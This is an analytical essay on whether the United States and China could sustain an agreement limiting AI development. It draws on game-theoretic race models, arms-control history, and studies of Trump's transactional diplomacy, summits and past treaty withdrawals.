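The weight d is the government's patience multiplied by the chance that the agreement gets through each period without collapsing for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as an election or a quarrel over Taiwan. A government has less reason to protect an agreement that will probably collapse anyway. With patience at 0.98 and no risk of such a collapse, the formula gives a limit of 34 periods of undetected cheating. If the agreement has only a 0.90 chance of surviving each period, d falls to 0.98 × 0.90, or 0.882, and the limit drops to 5.

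If a period is three months, the results are as follows.

| Chance the agreement survives each quarter | Chance it lasts a year | Longest undetected cheating at which restraint still pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100% | 34 quarters (8 years 6 months) |
| 0.98 | 92% | 17 quarters (4 years 3 months) |
| 0.95 | 81% | 9 quarters (2 years 3 months) |
| 0.90 | 66% | 5 quarters (1 year 3 months) |
| 0.80 | 41% | 2 quarters (6 months) |

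An agreement that rests on two leaders' friendship can still work, but the countries must be able to detect cheating much faster than if they both expected the agreement to outlast those leaders. That is a serious difficulty for AI, because a secret programme might gain a great deal in 15 months.

An agreement is also harder to sustain when racing alone pays more. If racing alone were worth 21 instead of 5, the right-hand side of the formula would rise to 0.9. A fully durable agreement could then withstand only 5 quarters of undetected cheating, and an agreement with a 0.90 chance of surviving each quarter could not withstand even one. Anyone who believes that the first country to build very advanced AI will dominate the other should expect agreements to be fragile.

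The formula also assumes that punishment immediately follows discovery. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank sceptical of arms control, doubts this (NIPP, 2026). It argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps honouring agreements after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, k should run until someone acts on the evidence, which may be long after an intelligence agency finds it. The American navy's complaints under the Incidents at Sea agreement are a counterexample, but they concerned dangerous manoeuvres in plain view.

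### Why rivals miss deals that both would like

A commitment problem arises when a promise is hard to believe because whoever makes it may later gain by breaking it. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, made commitment problems central to the modern study of war. Two states may fight even though a peaceful settlement would suit both, because one expects to become stronger and cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later.

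AI could produce the same problem. If the two countries agreed to limits while American companies were ahead and China then caught up, China would have reason to reopen the terms, and Washington would know this before signing. Beijing, in turn, worries that the United States will accept limits only until its companies make a breakthrough. Even if both governments sincerely intended to keep the agreement, they could be unable to bind themselves to keeping it later.

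States must settle the terms of an agreement before they can enforce it. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that a long shadow of the future makes enforcement easier but bargaining harder, because states have more reason to hold out for good terms when an agreement is going to last.

The payoffs above illustrate his argument. Suppose one version of a deal gives the United States 3.4 a quarter and China 2.6, and another reverses the numbers. The worse version would gain the United States 1.6 a quarter over racing, and the better version would gain it 2.4. If the United States were sure that China would give in after n quarters, it should hold out as long as its patience, raised to the power n, is at least 1.6/2.4, or 2/3. With patience of 0.98 it would wait up to 20 quarters, or five years, but with patience of 0.90 it would wait only three quarters.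 China can reason in the same way, and the two countries keep racing while both hold out.

Fearon thinks this explains the early Cold War arms competition better than theories that consider only enforcement. It would also help explain why Washington and Beijing agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel before any limits. Neither step gives either side a lasting advantage, so the two governments had little reason to hold out for better terms.

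Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer a different explanation for why rivals very rarely agree to arms control, even though negotiating could save the resources that arms races waste. They mainly blame monitoring, which has to reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that data confirming compliance can also expose other capabilities or targets.

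Every arms control agreement has a minimum level of openness, below which cheating is too easy, and a maximum, above which inspections reveal too much to a rival. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, however much both sides want one. Satellites kept SALT I within these limits because they could count missile silos without showing how the missiles worked. To confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, an inspector might need to learn what it is training, which could be a trade secret or a weapon. AI makes this problem worse because it has both civilian and military uses, and most of what an inspector would see is legitimate civilian work. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe a related dilemma, in which states want to curb costly military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses.

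Coe and Vaynman's evidence for their theory includes the superpowers' Cold War negotiations. Their original model lets only one side arm, but they show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can. The theory also implies that better relations may not produce arms control if inspection remains dangerous, and that bad relations don't necessarily prevent an agreement. An analysis in War on the Rocks also concludes that rivals can reach agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

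Political instability may sometimes help arms control. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make agreements possible. In the repeated game, by contrast, any risk of collapse makes cheating more attractive. Both can be true, because the conditions that lead rivals to negotiate may differ from those that sustain an agreement.

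### What formal models of an AI race add

The general theory leaves out a danger particular to AI, which is that a country might win the race and still lose control of what it built. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of this danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team in their model has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Safety takes effort, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to 1, where it considers that victory as bad as a disaster.

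Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than s − 0.3. It will do so if s − 0.3 is greater than (1 − e)s, the value it puts on the leader's victory, where e is the level of enmity. To keep its lead, the leader must therefore hold its safety to at most 0.3/e. At full enmity (e = 1) it chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At half that enmity it can choose 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%. In this model, easing hostility reduces the danger even if nobody limits AI, which is itself an argument for détente.

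In the model, danger can also rise as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is behind has reason to gamble. But the model has only one round, so teams can't watch a rival and respond. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, add that the model leaves out why players invest in the race.

In a model published by the RAND research institute, two identical countries choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace of AI development and a faster one with less attention to risk. One assumption is that exactly one country will be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thought in most or all economic and military work. If the perceived advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of haste, both countries are likely to accelerate. If the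 perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Because the result depends on perceptions, shared evidence about risk could change behaviour even if the technology stayed the same.

Other models of the US-China race leave less room for cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also begins with a prisoner's dilemma and finds that the two countries sabotage each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. In his model, repeating the game worsens the outcome, as do "wonder weapons" and the chance to strike first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds cumulative risks that threaten both countries. Tan, in *The Suicide Region* (2025), models a race in which each player fears that the other will move first. He uses it to explain why both countries speed up investment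 while admitting that AI could fail catastrophically. He expects that even a serious accident would not slow them as long as the winner takes everything, which is a reason to doubt that incident reports alone will lead to restraint.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let the players watch each other and change speed. Two firms develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest that AI itself can advance. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The outcome depends on λ, a summary measure of the risk of disaster in an unrestrained race:

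- Below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint is impossible, because even a race that both firms join pays better than holding back together.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable, so expectations decide.
- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and an unconditional race is not, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows.

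In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier. They then suppose that each firm can hide new models for a fixed time before releasing them. In the middle range, restraint then survives only if the hidden period is short enough, as with k in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Restraint can survive any delay if the danger is great enough. If the danger is too small, even quick disclosure does not help.

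The earlier *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) suggests that faster monitoring can also backfire. In its model, stopping is permanent and each firm learns of the other's stop after a random delay. If news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, because stopping first achieves little. Each firm also fears that its rival is a type that will never stop, and when trust is low, rational firms race until disaster. At a middling level of trust, they could agree to stop on the same day, but quick monitoring tempts each to keep going until it has seen the other stop. Even faster monitoring solves this problem by making it worthwhile to stop first. For governments, this means that insisting on seeing the other side act first can lead to deadlock, and that an agreement should specify the order of each side's steps.

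*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to modelling an actual US-China agreement. In its model, two countries pause their most advanced AI development when one is six months behind the other. Their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret programme that starts later in the pause runs faster. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of cheating to catch up. After both countries have complied for a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the visible gap between them has not changed.

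Gan combines this shrinking window with the cost of monitoring. A shorter window requires more monitoring to deter cheating, and neither country will accept monitoring that costs more than it gains from cooperating. In his main example, the agreement stops holding when the window falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold through month 31.8, but at double the cost it could not start. A two-month delay between discovery and response would end the agreement at month 10.9, which lends some support to NIPP's complaint about slow responses. More equal rivals also have less time. If the second country had as many chips as the first and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start at the original monitoring cost.

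These dates are only illustrations, since Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. He also counts only the financial cost of monitoring and leaves out the loss of secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider decisive. Including that loss would shorten the agreement or prevent it. Gan's standard is also weaker than catching cheaters, because it requires only enough monitoring to deter a rational country from cheating. At the lowest level that does so in his example, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and many American senators would call a treaty with those odds a bad one.

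*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes from a simpler model of two rival blocs that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first country to break it the smallest extra chance of winning the race. If an agreement only checks what countries do, either country could quit suddenly and restart at full speed, so negotiators should also consider how much it could gain in the months after leaving.

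### Disputes over the game and its players

Much of the argument over AI agreements is about which game the two countries are playing. Root and the RAND team begin with the prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. They argue that if such AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing for it would also raise the risks of war, loss of control and damage to democracy, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

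The estimate matters because it can turn one game into the other. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, racing by either country or both carries a chance q of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A country that races alone then expects 5(1 − q). This is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint if q is above 0.4, so the game becomes a stag hunt above that threshold and remains a prisoner's dilemma below it. Much of the dispute about which game applies is therefore about how dangerous advanced AI is.

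An agreement requires both governments to be worried. If one puts q at 0.5 and the other at 0.1, the second will race whatever happens, and the first, knowing this, will race too. Trump's public rejection of AI controls is therefore a strategic problem as well as a domestic one, because it gives Beijing reason to doubt that he sees the danger. Some experts doubt that slowing down is a shared interest. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make the strategic balance more stable.

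What an agreement needs may depend on the kind of AI decision it covers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models, treats capability races and limits on autonomous weapons as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination problem, in which the players mainly need to choose the same thing. If that is roughly right, the November understanding on military AI needs some way to check compliance, while an exchange of testing methods mostly needs mutual confidence. The incident channel is partly a coordination problem, since both governments benefit from using the same definitions, but a country that has caused an incident may still be tempted to hide it.

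The models also simplify who the players are. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, whereas Fudenberg and Koh model profit-seeking firms and suggest only that their results might apply to the United States and China. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share the same total resources, more goes into speed and the danger rises. A government may struggle to keep a promise of restraint to another country if its own companies are competing fiercely at home.

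Companies also make cheating harder to interpret. *Arms Races and Cooperation*, a study of arms races that did not end in war, lists poor intelligence, deliberate deception and problems of control among the uncertainties that make cooperation difficult. If a Chinese laboratory broke an agreed limit, Washington would have to decide whether Beijing had ordered the violation, allowed it or missed it. The simple repeated game does not account for honest mistakes. Its harshest strategy, racing forever after one violation, would destroy a useful agreement over a single company's misconduct. The Incidents at Sea reviews, by contrast, gave the parties a chance to correct a violation.

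### Conditions for a US-China agreement

An agreement that limits what the two countries do with AI would have to meet six conditions. The right-hand column compares each condition with the public record as of early December 2026.

| Condition | United States and China now |
|---|---|
| Each government prefers mutual restraint to a race and believes the other does too | Both endorse human control in general terms, but Trump opposes new controls |
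| Neither expects much better terms by waiting | No terms for limits on the table |
| The victim can discover cheating and respond before it pays | No agreed means of checking |
| Inspection proves compliance without exposing important secrets | No public sign that the two have discussed it |
| The agreement is likely to survive a quarrel or a new leader | The arrangements depend heavily on a few senior people |
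| Each government can make its own companies comply | Neither has announced rules for this purpose |

Even modest steps must meet the first condition, and the other five matter more as the temptation to cheat grows. The two countries can open a channel for warnings without inspectors, and how each uses it would give the other some evidence of its honesty. A ceiling on data centre size would be easier to check than a limit on what happens inside the centres, but it would still need a credible response to violations. A pause in frontier development would have to meet all six conditions, and on Gan's figures its terms would also have to tighten as chips accumulate.

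The conditions can partly make up for one another. An agreement that is unlikely to last long can still work if violations are detected quickly, and slower inspections can be enough if the agreement is durable. An agreement that is both easy to abandon and hard to verify would hold only if both governments feared the race itself enough to keep it.

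## How transactional deal-making differs, and what studies of it find

In *The Art of the Deal* (1987), Trump wrote that when negotiating he aims very high, keeps pushing, and sometimes settles for less than he sought. He also places great value on personal trust. After meeting North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018, he said, "I think he trusts me, and I trust him." Wheeler and Holmes cite this remark as a warning in *Trump and Putin should not meet face-to-face (at least not like this)*. Transactional deal-making applies this approach to relations between governments, with leaders negotiating specific exchanges through threats, deadlines and personal rapport and relying little on written rules and procedures.

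Trump has refined the method in his second term, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Demand Everything, Secure Enough* (2026). His threats now often come with a way out that officials have arranged in advance, and he uses leverage from one dispute in another instead of treating each deal separately, as he used to. He also prefers personal envoys to ambassadors. The African Mirror's *How Donald Trump has changed the way diplomacy is done* names his son-in-law Jared Kushner and the property developer Steve Witkoff among them. But his main negotiator on China is Bessent, who has a government department to support him.

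Transactional deals tend to be loosely worded. NOTUS, an American news site, observed from Beijing in May that Trump's diplomacy at times puts the relationship above the details. Vague terms let both leaders claim a win and postpone arguments that might prevent a deal, but they also make it more likely that the two governments will later disagree about what they promised.

### How it compares with formal arms control

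| | Formal arms control | Transactional deal-making |
|---|---|---|
| Who negotiates | Delegations of diplomats, officers and scientists, with leaders settling the hardest points | The leaders and a few people they trust |
| What they write | One joint text with definitions, limits and means of checking | A short text, or a separate announcement from each side |
| How they treat time | Talks take years and the terms run for a fixed period or indefinitely | Deadlines force decisions, and short truces need renewing |
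| How they handle breaches | A standing commission or yearly review hears complaints | One leader calls the other, or threatens him again |
| What happens when a leader leaves | The agreement stands until a successor formally withdraws | The successor decides whether any agreement exists |

Real negotiations mix the two approaches. Nixon and Kissinger settled parts of SALT I through a private channel to the Soviet ambassador, without telling their own delegation. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev spent most of their time without advisers, and Reagan made a proposal so sweeping that he came under pressure to retract it. Druckman and Wallensteen (2017), in *Summit Meetings*, recount how officials then took over and produced the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They conclude that summits are better suited to turning points than to details.

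The 1986 Reykjavik summit is probably the best precedent for Trump's method, because the leaders broke a deadlock that their officials had not, though officials still had to negotiate the details afterwards. A deadline can force a decision about a tariff rate, which is a single number, but it helps much less with an AI agreement if nobody has yet defined what counts as an incident.

### Trading across issues

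Issue linkage means making a concession in one field depend on a concession in another. It can make deals possible that neither field would support alone. For example, a duty to report AI incidents might leave the United States 5 points better off and China 2 worse off, while a tariff cut might leave China 6 better off and the United States 3 worse off. China would refuse the first by itself and the United States would refuse the second, but the package leaves the United States 2 points better off and China 4. Such trades are harder in formal arms control because missile negotiators have no authority over tariffs. Bessent and He have that authority or can get it quickly.

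Linkage also changes the reward for cheating, since a country that breaks its AI promise may lose the trade deal too. In the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint paid if d^k, the weight on the next quarter raised to the number of quarters of undetected cheating, was at least 0.5. If the trade deal is worth another 2 points a quarter to each country, and both deals end when either does, the threshold falls to 1/3:

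d^k ≥ (7 − 5)/(7 − 1) = 1/3.

That makes cheating less attractive, but the AI agreement can now also collapse because of a dispute over soybeans. With patience set at 0.98 and a 0.95 chance that the AI agreement survives each quarter, the results depend on how durable the trade deal is.

| Arrangement | Longest undetected cheating at which restraint still pays |
|---|---|
| AI agreement alone | 9 quarters |
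| Linked to a trade deal with a 0.99 chance of surviving each quarter | 13 quarters |
| Linked to a trade deal with a 0.95 chance | 8 quarters |
| Linked to a trade deal with a 0.90 chance | 6 quarters |

Tying AI to trade therefore helps if trade is the more stable of the two. The current trade truce has only weeks left, so it is a poor basis for an AI agreement. It would be safer to use trade to get an AI agreement signed and then separate the two, though this would remove the extra penalty for cheating. Trading chips for safety promises raises another problem, because the chips would also help China build the AI that the agreement is meant to restrain.

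### Threats that the other side can believe

The "madman theory" holds that a leader who seems irrational can make an otherwise unbelievable threat credible. Daniel Ellsberg and Thomas Schelling developed the idea while studying nuclear strategy early in the Cold War, and Nixon tried it as president. According to an essay from Tufts University, neither theorist recommended it to a president, and Nixon's attempts won him no concessions.

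In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2019), Roseanne McManus, then at Pennsylvania State University, ran the first large statistical test. She used news reports to measure which leaders had a reputation for madness, then examined how well they deterred challenges and how they fared in crises. The reputation harmed deterrence. It sometimes did harm in crises too, though it could help under certain conditions. According to the Tufts essay's account of her research, it helps more if a leader seems to have extreme goals than if he uses extreme tactics, and more if he seems mad about one matter than if he seems mad by nature. Trump has threatened so many governments over so many subjects that he probably seems mad by nature, which makes his reputation less useful.

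McManus's analysis suggests that the harm comes from a commitment problem. A threat works only if the target also believes that giving in will end it. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox?*, the abstract of a business-school talk, describes the same trade-off, in which perceived madness makes threats more credible and promises of peace less credible, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong.

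Simple arithmetic shows how the two effects can work against each other. Washington threatens China with harm worth H unless China makes a concession that costs it C. China expects Washington to act with probability t if it refuses, and to hold back with probability a if it complies. Refusing costs China tH on average, while complying costs C + (1 − a)H, so China should comply only if

C ≤ (t + a − 1)H.

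With t at 0.6 and a at 0.9, the threat can extract a concession worth up to 0.5H. A wilder reputation might raise t to 0.9 but lower a to 0.4, making the threat more believable but reducing the most it can extract to 0.3H.

One proposal for an AI deal depends on such a threat. Jason Hausenloy, an AI safety researcher, argued in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) that Trump's taste for direct, bilateral negotiation suits an agreement with China to prevent AI far beyond human ability. If Trump needs to apply pressure, Hausenloy writes, he can threaten cyberattacks on data centres that break the rules. Beijing would then want to know how it could prove that a data centre was following the rules, and whether the proof would satisfy a president who was also using the threat for other purposes. The arranged exits that Modern Diplomacy describes would help if both governments knew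 the terms in advance.

Unpredictability can also cause problems at home. Five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius* found that perceived madness brought limited advantages in coercion, but also domestic barriers that make the strategy less effective. This result is somewhat more favorable to the strategy than most earlier research.

McManus's cross-national data have the advantage of covering real disputes. But they show how leaders with a certain reputation fared on average, so they are weak evidence of how Xi judges Trump after years of dealing with him. They also concern deterrence and crises, where a leader usually wants an opponent to stop or back down. An AI agreement, by contrast, would require China to keep restraining its own laboratories long after the threat was no longer in the news.

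### The hawk's advantage

The saying that "only Nixon could go to China" means that a leader known for favouring confrontation (a hawk) can make peace more easily than one known for favouring compromise (a dove). Mattes and Weeks tested this idea in survey experiments (*Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, 2019) and found that hawks do face fewer domestic obstacles when they start to mend relations with an enemy.

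Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, explain what happens when a dovish president tries to get an arms control treaty ratified. In their model, the president and a few specialist senators know whether the rival can be trusted to keep the treaty, but the senator with the deciding vote does not. A very dovish president would like to cut arms even if the rival cheats, so his assurances do little to persuade that senator. He needs a hawkish specialist to endorse the treaty, and the specialist can demand concessions in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium. The deciding senator can believe the endorsement even knowing that the president made concessions to get it, because a hawkish specialist would refuse if the treaty and the concessions together were unsafe.

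Kreps and colleagues' list of 15 major arms control treaties since 1945 fits their argument fairly well. Republican presidents signed nine, and the Senate eventually approved all of them, with at least 88% of voting Republican senators in favour each time. Of the six that Democratic presidents signed, the Senate approved four and rejected one, and Jimmy Carter withdrew the other, SALT II. Kreps and colleagues caution that the difference in success rates is not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few treaties.

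The case studies are more informative. To win over the military for SALT I, Nixon agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, which Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do anyway." Carter had cancelled the B-1 and had a harder time with SALT II. He nearly won the support of Senator Sam Nunn, a respected Democratic hawk, by offering more defence spending, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended the treaty's chances. Barack Obama won Senate approval for New START in 2010 after agreeing to a major modernisation of American nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could require similar concessions. For instance, a senator might support a ceiling on data centres in return for more spending on military AI that the ceiling did not cover.

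A hawk's endorsement of a deal carries weight because people assume he would rather not cooperate. Whether Trump would have this advantage depends on what people think he wants. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump was flattering, Xi was resolute. The difference spoke volumes* (2026) contrasts his conciliatory tone in Beijing with his rhetoric about China at home. If senators believed he wanted a deal with Xi for its own sake, his endorsement would carry less weight, as a dove's does. His position is stronger on AI, because he has opposed controls so publicly that people would not expect him to propose a limit.

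Trump may never ask the Senate to approve a deal with China, since a dialogue, an incident channel or a statement about military AI needs no ratification. Kreps and colleagues note that polarisation gives presidents more reason to avoid the treaty process. A president who avoids it doesn't have to make extra concessions to win senators' votes, but he also leaves no senators on record in favour of the arrangement.

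Michael Goldfien of the US Naval War College argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. An autocrat has no voters to convince, so his own eagerness for an agreement matters more than his credibility with the public. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) examines two cases in which an elected hawk negotiated with an autocratic dove, Reagan with Gorbachev and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin with the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat. Begin's record as a hardliner reassured Israelis, 75% of whom supported the Camp David accords just before their parliament voted. Sadat kept negotiating while several of his foreign ministers resigned.

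If Goldfien is right, a lasting improvement in relations would require both Trump's reputation as a hawk and a Chinese leader who wants better relations. Goldfien suggests that the emergence of doves in Beijing or Moscow could matter as much as hawks in the West. But he studied two rivalries that ended, so his cases cannot show how often a hawk and a dove fail to end one. He also cites research suggesting that foreign governments and publics find doves more attractive partners, which would offset some of a hawk's advantage at home.

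Survey experiments, which are now common, have different limits. *Bringing the Public Back In* counts 27 articles with experiments on the American public in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* alone between 2020 and 2024. Researchers typically change one feature of a scenario, such as the leader's reputation, and hold everything else constant so they can tell what caused a change in opinion. But Americans already have firm views about Trump, and a questionnaire cannot give him a new reputation. The respondents also do not include Xi or the officials around him. Findings about troop withdrawals or arms cuts, which people can picture, may not apply to a promise about how companies train software.

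### What leaders gain by meeting

Trump's faith in personal rapport has some academic support. In *Social bonding in diplomacy*, Holmes and Wheeler (2019) propose four conditions for a bond between leaders: they meet in person, keep outsiders away, concentrate on the same thing and share a mood. Their theory draws on sociology and studies of speed dating. They contrast Reagan and Gorbachev, who built trust over four summits between 1985 and 1988, with John F. Kennedy, who left Vienna in 1961 feeling that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had dominated him. They think that encounter encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, which suggests that a personal meeting can also make a rivalry more dangerous.

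Meeting in person may also help leaders judge each other's intentions. EA WorldView's *It all gets down to the conduct of foreign policy being personal* summarises work by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, who finds that leaders look for "vivid indicators" of sincerity, such as facial expressions and body language. William & Mary's *Book defends the value of face-to-face diplomacy* sets out the usual objections, which are that leaders lie and change their minds, and that regimes change. Even if Trump judged Xi's intentions correctly, he would not learn from this what a private laboratory in Hangzhou was training.

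Keeping outsiders away may help two leaders bond, but Wheeler and Holmes worry about Trump's habit of meeting adversaries with only interpreters present, because without note-takers there is no official record of what anyone promised. A shared record would settle questions such as what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about military AI. Leaders could talk alone and then have their officials write down the result before they part.

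Holmes and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *The psychological logic of peace summits*, compare the success at Camp David in 1978 with the failure there in 2000 and attribute the difference to empathy, which means understanding the other side's view without necessarily sharing it. Yet Begin and Sadat disliked each other, and Druckman and Wallensteen write that meeting directly made this worse. Carter had separated them by the third day, and he then carried proposals between their cabins for ten days. They came to understand each other's views largely through him, and the United States and China have no such mediator.

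One study cites Camp David as evidence for the role of empathy, while another cites it as evidence for pairing a hawk with a dove. The Reagan-Gorbachev summits are likewise used to support different explanations. With so few great successes to study, researchers cannot easily tell which factor mattered.

Studies with larger datasets find less benefit from summits. Druckman and Wallensteen collected 103 meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014 and compared them with the wars each country was fighting. After the Cold War, years with more summits were also years with more American involvement in war, with correlations of 0.77 before and during the summit year and 0.80 after it. They conclude that wars prompt summits and that summits do little to reduce wars, although weaker correlations after a one-year lag mean a delayed effect is possible. Their measure is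 poorly suited to assessing détente, however, because it counts wars against third parties and so could miss a summit that made Washington and Moscow less likely to fight each other. The data also cannot show what would have happened without the meetings.

*China's diplomatic leverage on North Korean provocations*, a study of the two countries between 1995 and 2019, is more encouraging. High-level meetings of all kinds coincided with fewer missile and nuclear tests combined, but only meetings between the top leaders were associated with fewer nuclear tests. However, China is North Korea's main partner, and Pyongyang may simply have avoided tests when it expected a summit.

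The Asia Society has compiled 136 direct conversations between American and Chinese leaders, from Nixon's meeting with Mao Zedong in February 1972 to a call between Trump and Xi in February 2026. *What Five Decades of Summits Reveal About U.S.-China Relations* (2026) draws on this record to argue that meetings rarely transform the relationship but can make it less volatile if the governments handle them well. This modest claim fits the other evidence better than the hope of a breakthrough does.

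Even a summit that produces few written commitments may ease public hostility. Plithides (2021), in *Why Summit Optics May Help De-escalate Public Appetite for Conflict*, found that joint photographs of Trump and Kim in Singapore made Americans less bellicose towards North Korea, although the summit had no effect on Trump's approval rating. Calmer public opinion would not itself make AI systems safer, but this study, one of the few to test Trump himself, suggests that his public warmth towards Xi could give him more room to compromise.

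Leaders also have their own reasons to meet. According to *Cold War Tango*, a dataset of when American and Soviet leaders sought summits, time in office and job security explained their wishes better than strategic or economic concerns did. Frequent meetings are therefore weak evidence that either government wants restraint.

### When the leaders leave

Opinions differ on why relations between Trump and Xi have stayed as calm as they have. A commentary from RSIS (2026) credits a resilient personal relationship that has kept both men restrained through tariffs and technology curbs, though it presents this as a perception. Rory Truex, who studies Chinese politics at Princeton, said in an interview with Princeton SPIA (2026) that he thinks both governments have seen the limits of their own power and how much economic damage the other can do.

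Both explanations predict calm while Trump and Xi are in power, so the present calm is not evidence for one over the other. They differ on what happens under the next president, who would still fear economic damage but would not inherit Trump's friendship with Xi. Truex's explanation is more convincing because it also accounts for why two governments with such hostile bureaucracies keep returning to trade talks.

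Personal diplomacy can weaken even before a leader leaves office. Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability*, argues that Trump and Xi's "principal to principal" model works only as well as each man's political strength at home allows. Responsible Statecraft (2026) is more pessimistic, doubting that a personal arrangement between an impulsive president and a leader who shares little power can be reached, let alone last. The article *‘Trumplomacy’ as a phenomenon of foreign policy decision-making* similarly argues that informal channels and a small circle of confidants make Trump's diplomacy in general fast but weaken the institutions that would have to sustain its results.

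A formal treaty does not completely bind successors either, but the United States had to give six months' notice and publicly defend its decision before it could leave the ABM Treaty. Without giving notice or a public explanation, a new president could abandon an understanding that exists only in two leaders' memories.

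## Trump's record in arms control and other major negotiations

In his first term Trump took the United States out of three arms agreements, and in February 2026 he let a fourth expire. He also became the first sitting American president to meet a North Korean leader, signed a large trade deal with China, brokered accords between Israel and several Arab states, and went to war with Iran while negotiating with it. These cases offer some evidence of how he treats both his own agreements and those he inherited.

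### Three withdrawals

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), capped uranium enrichment at 3.67%, far below the 90% or so that weapons normally use. Trump objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles. He withdrew from it in May 2018, while International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, and reimposed sanctions to force Iran into a broader agreement. Two years later he had no such agreement, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium was nearly eight times what the deal had allowed. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%.

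The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile, and NATO later agreed. China had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. Trump gave notice in February 2019 and withdrew in August, saying he wanted Russia and China to negotiate a better agreement. Sixteen days after the withdrawal, the Pentagon tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. Two years after the withdrawal there was no replacement, and in 2025 Russia dropped its declared moratorium on deploying these missiles.

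Under the Open Skies Treaty, more than thirty countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance planes over their territory. The Trump administration complained that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. In May 2020 it gave notice that it would withdraw, offering to reconsider if Russia complied, and it left that November. Russia left about a year later. The other members kept the treaty in force, but it no longer covered the two countries whose forces mattered most.

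Biden did not reverse any of these exits. He decided against rejoining Open Skies and failed to revive the Iran deal, so a foreign government could reasonably conclude that an American withdrawal is hard to undo even under a new president.

### North Korea

Trump threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in 2017, then met Kim Jong Un in Singapore on June 12, 2018, before their officials had agreed on what either country would do. He wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. In a joint statement of about a page, Kim promised to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" and Trump promised security guarantees. They set no timetable, arranged no inspections and did not define "denuclearization". The United States took the word to mean North Korean disarmament, but North Korea had long taken it to also include an end to American nuclear protection of South Korea.

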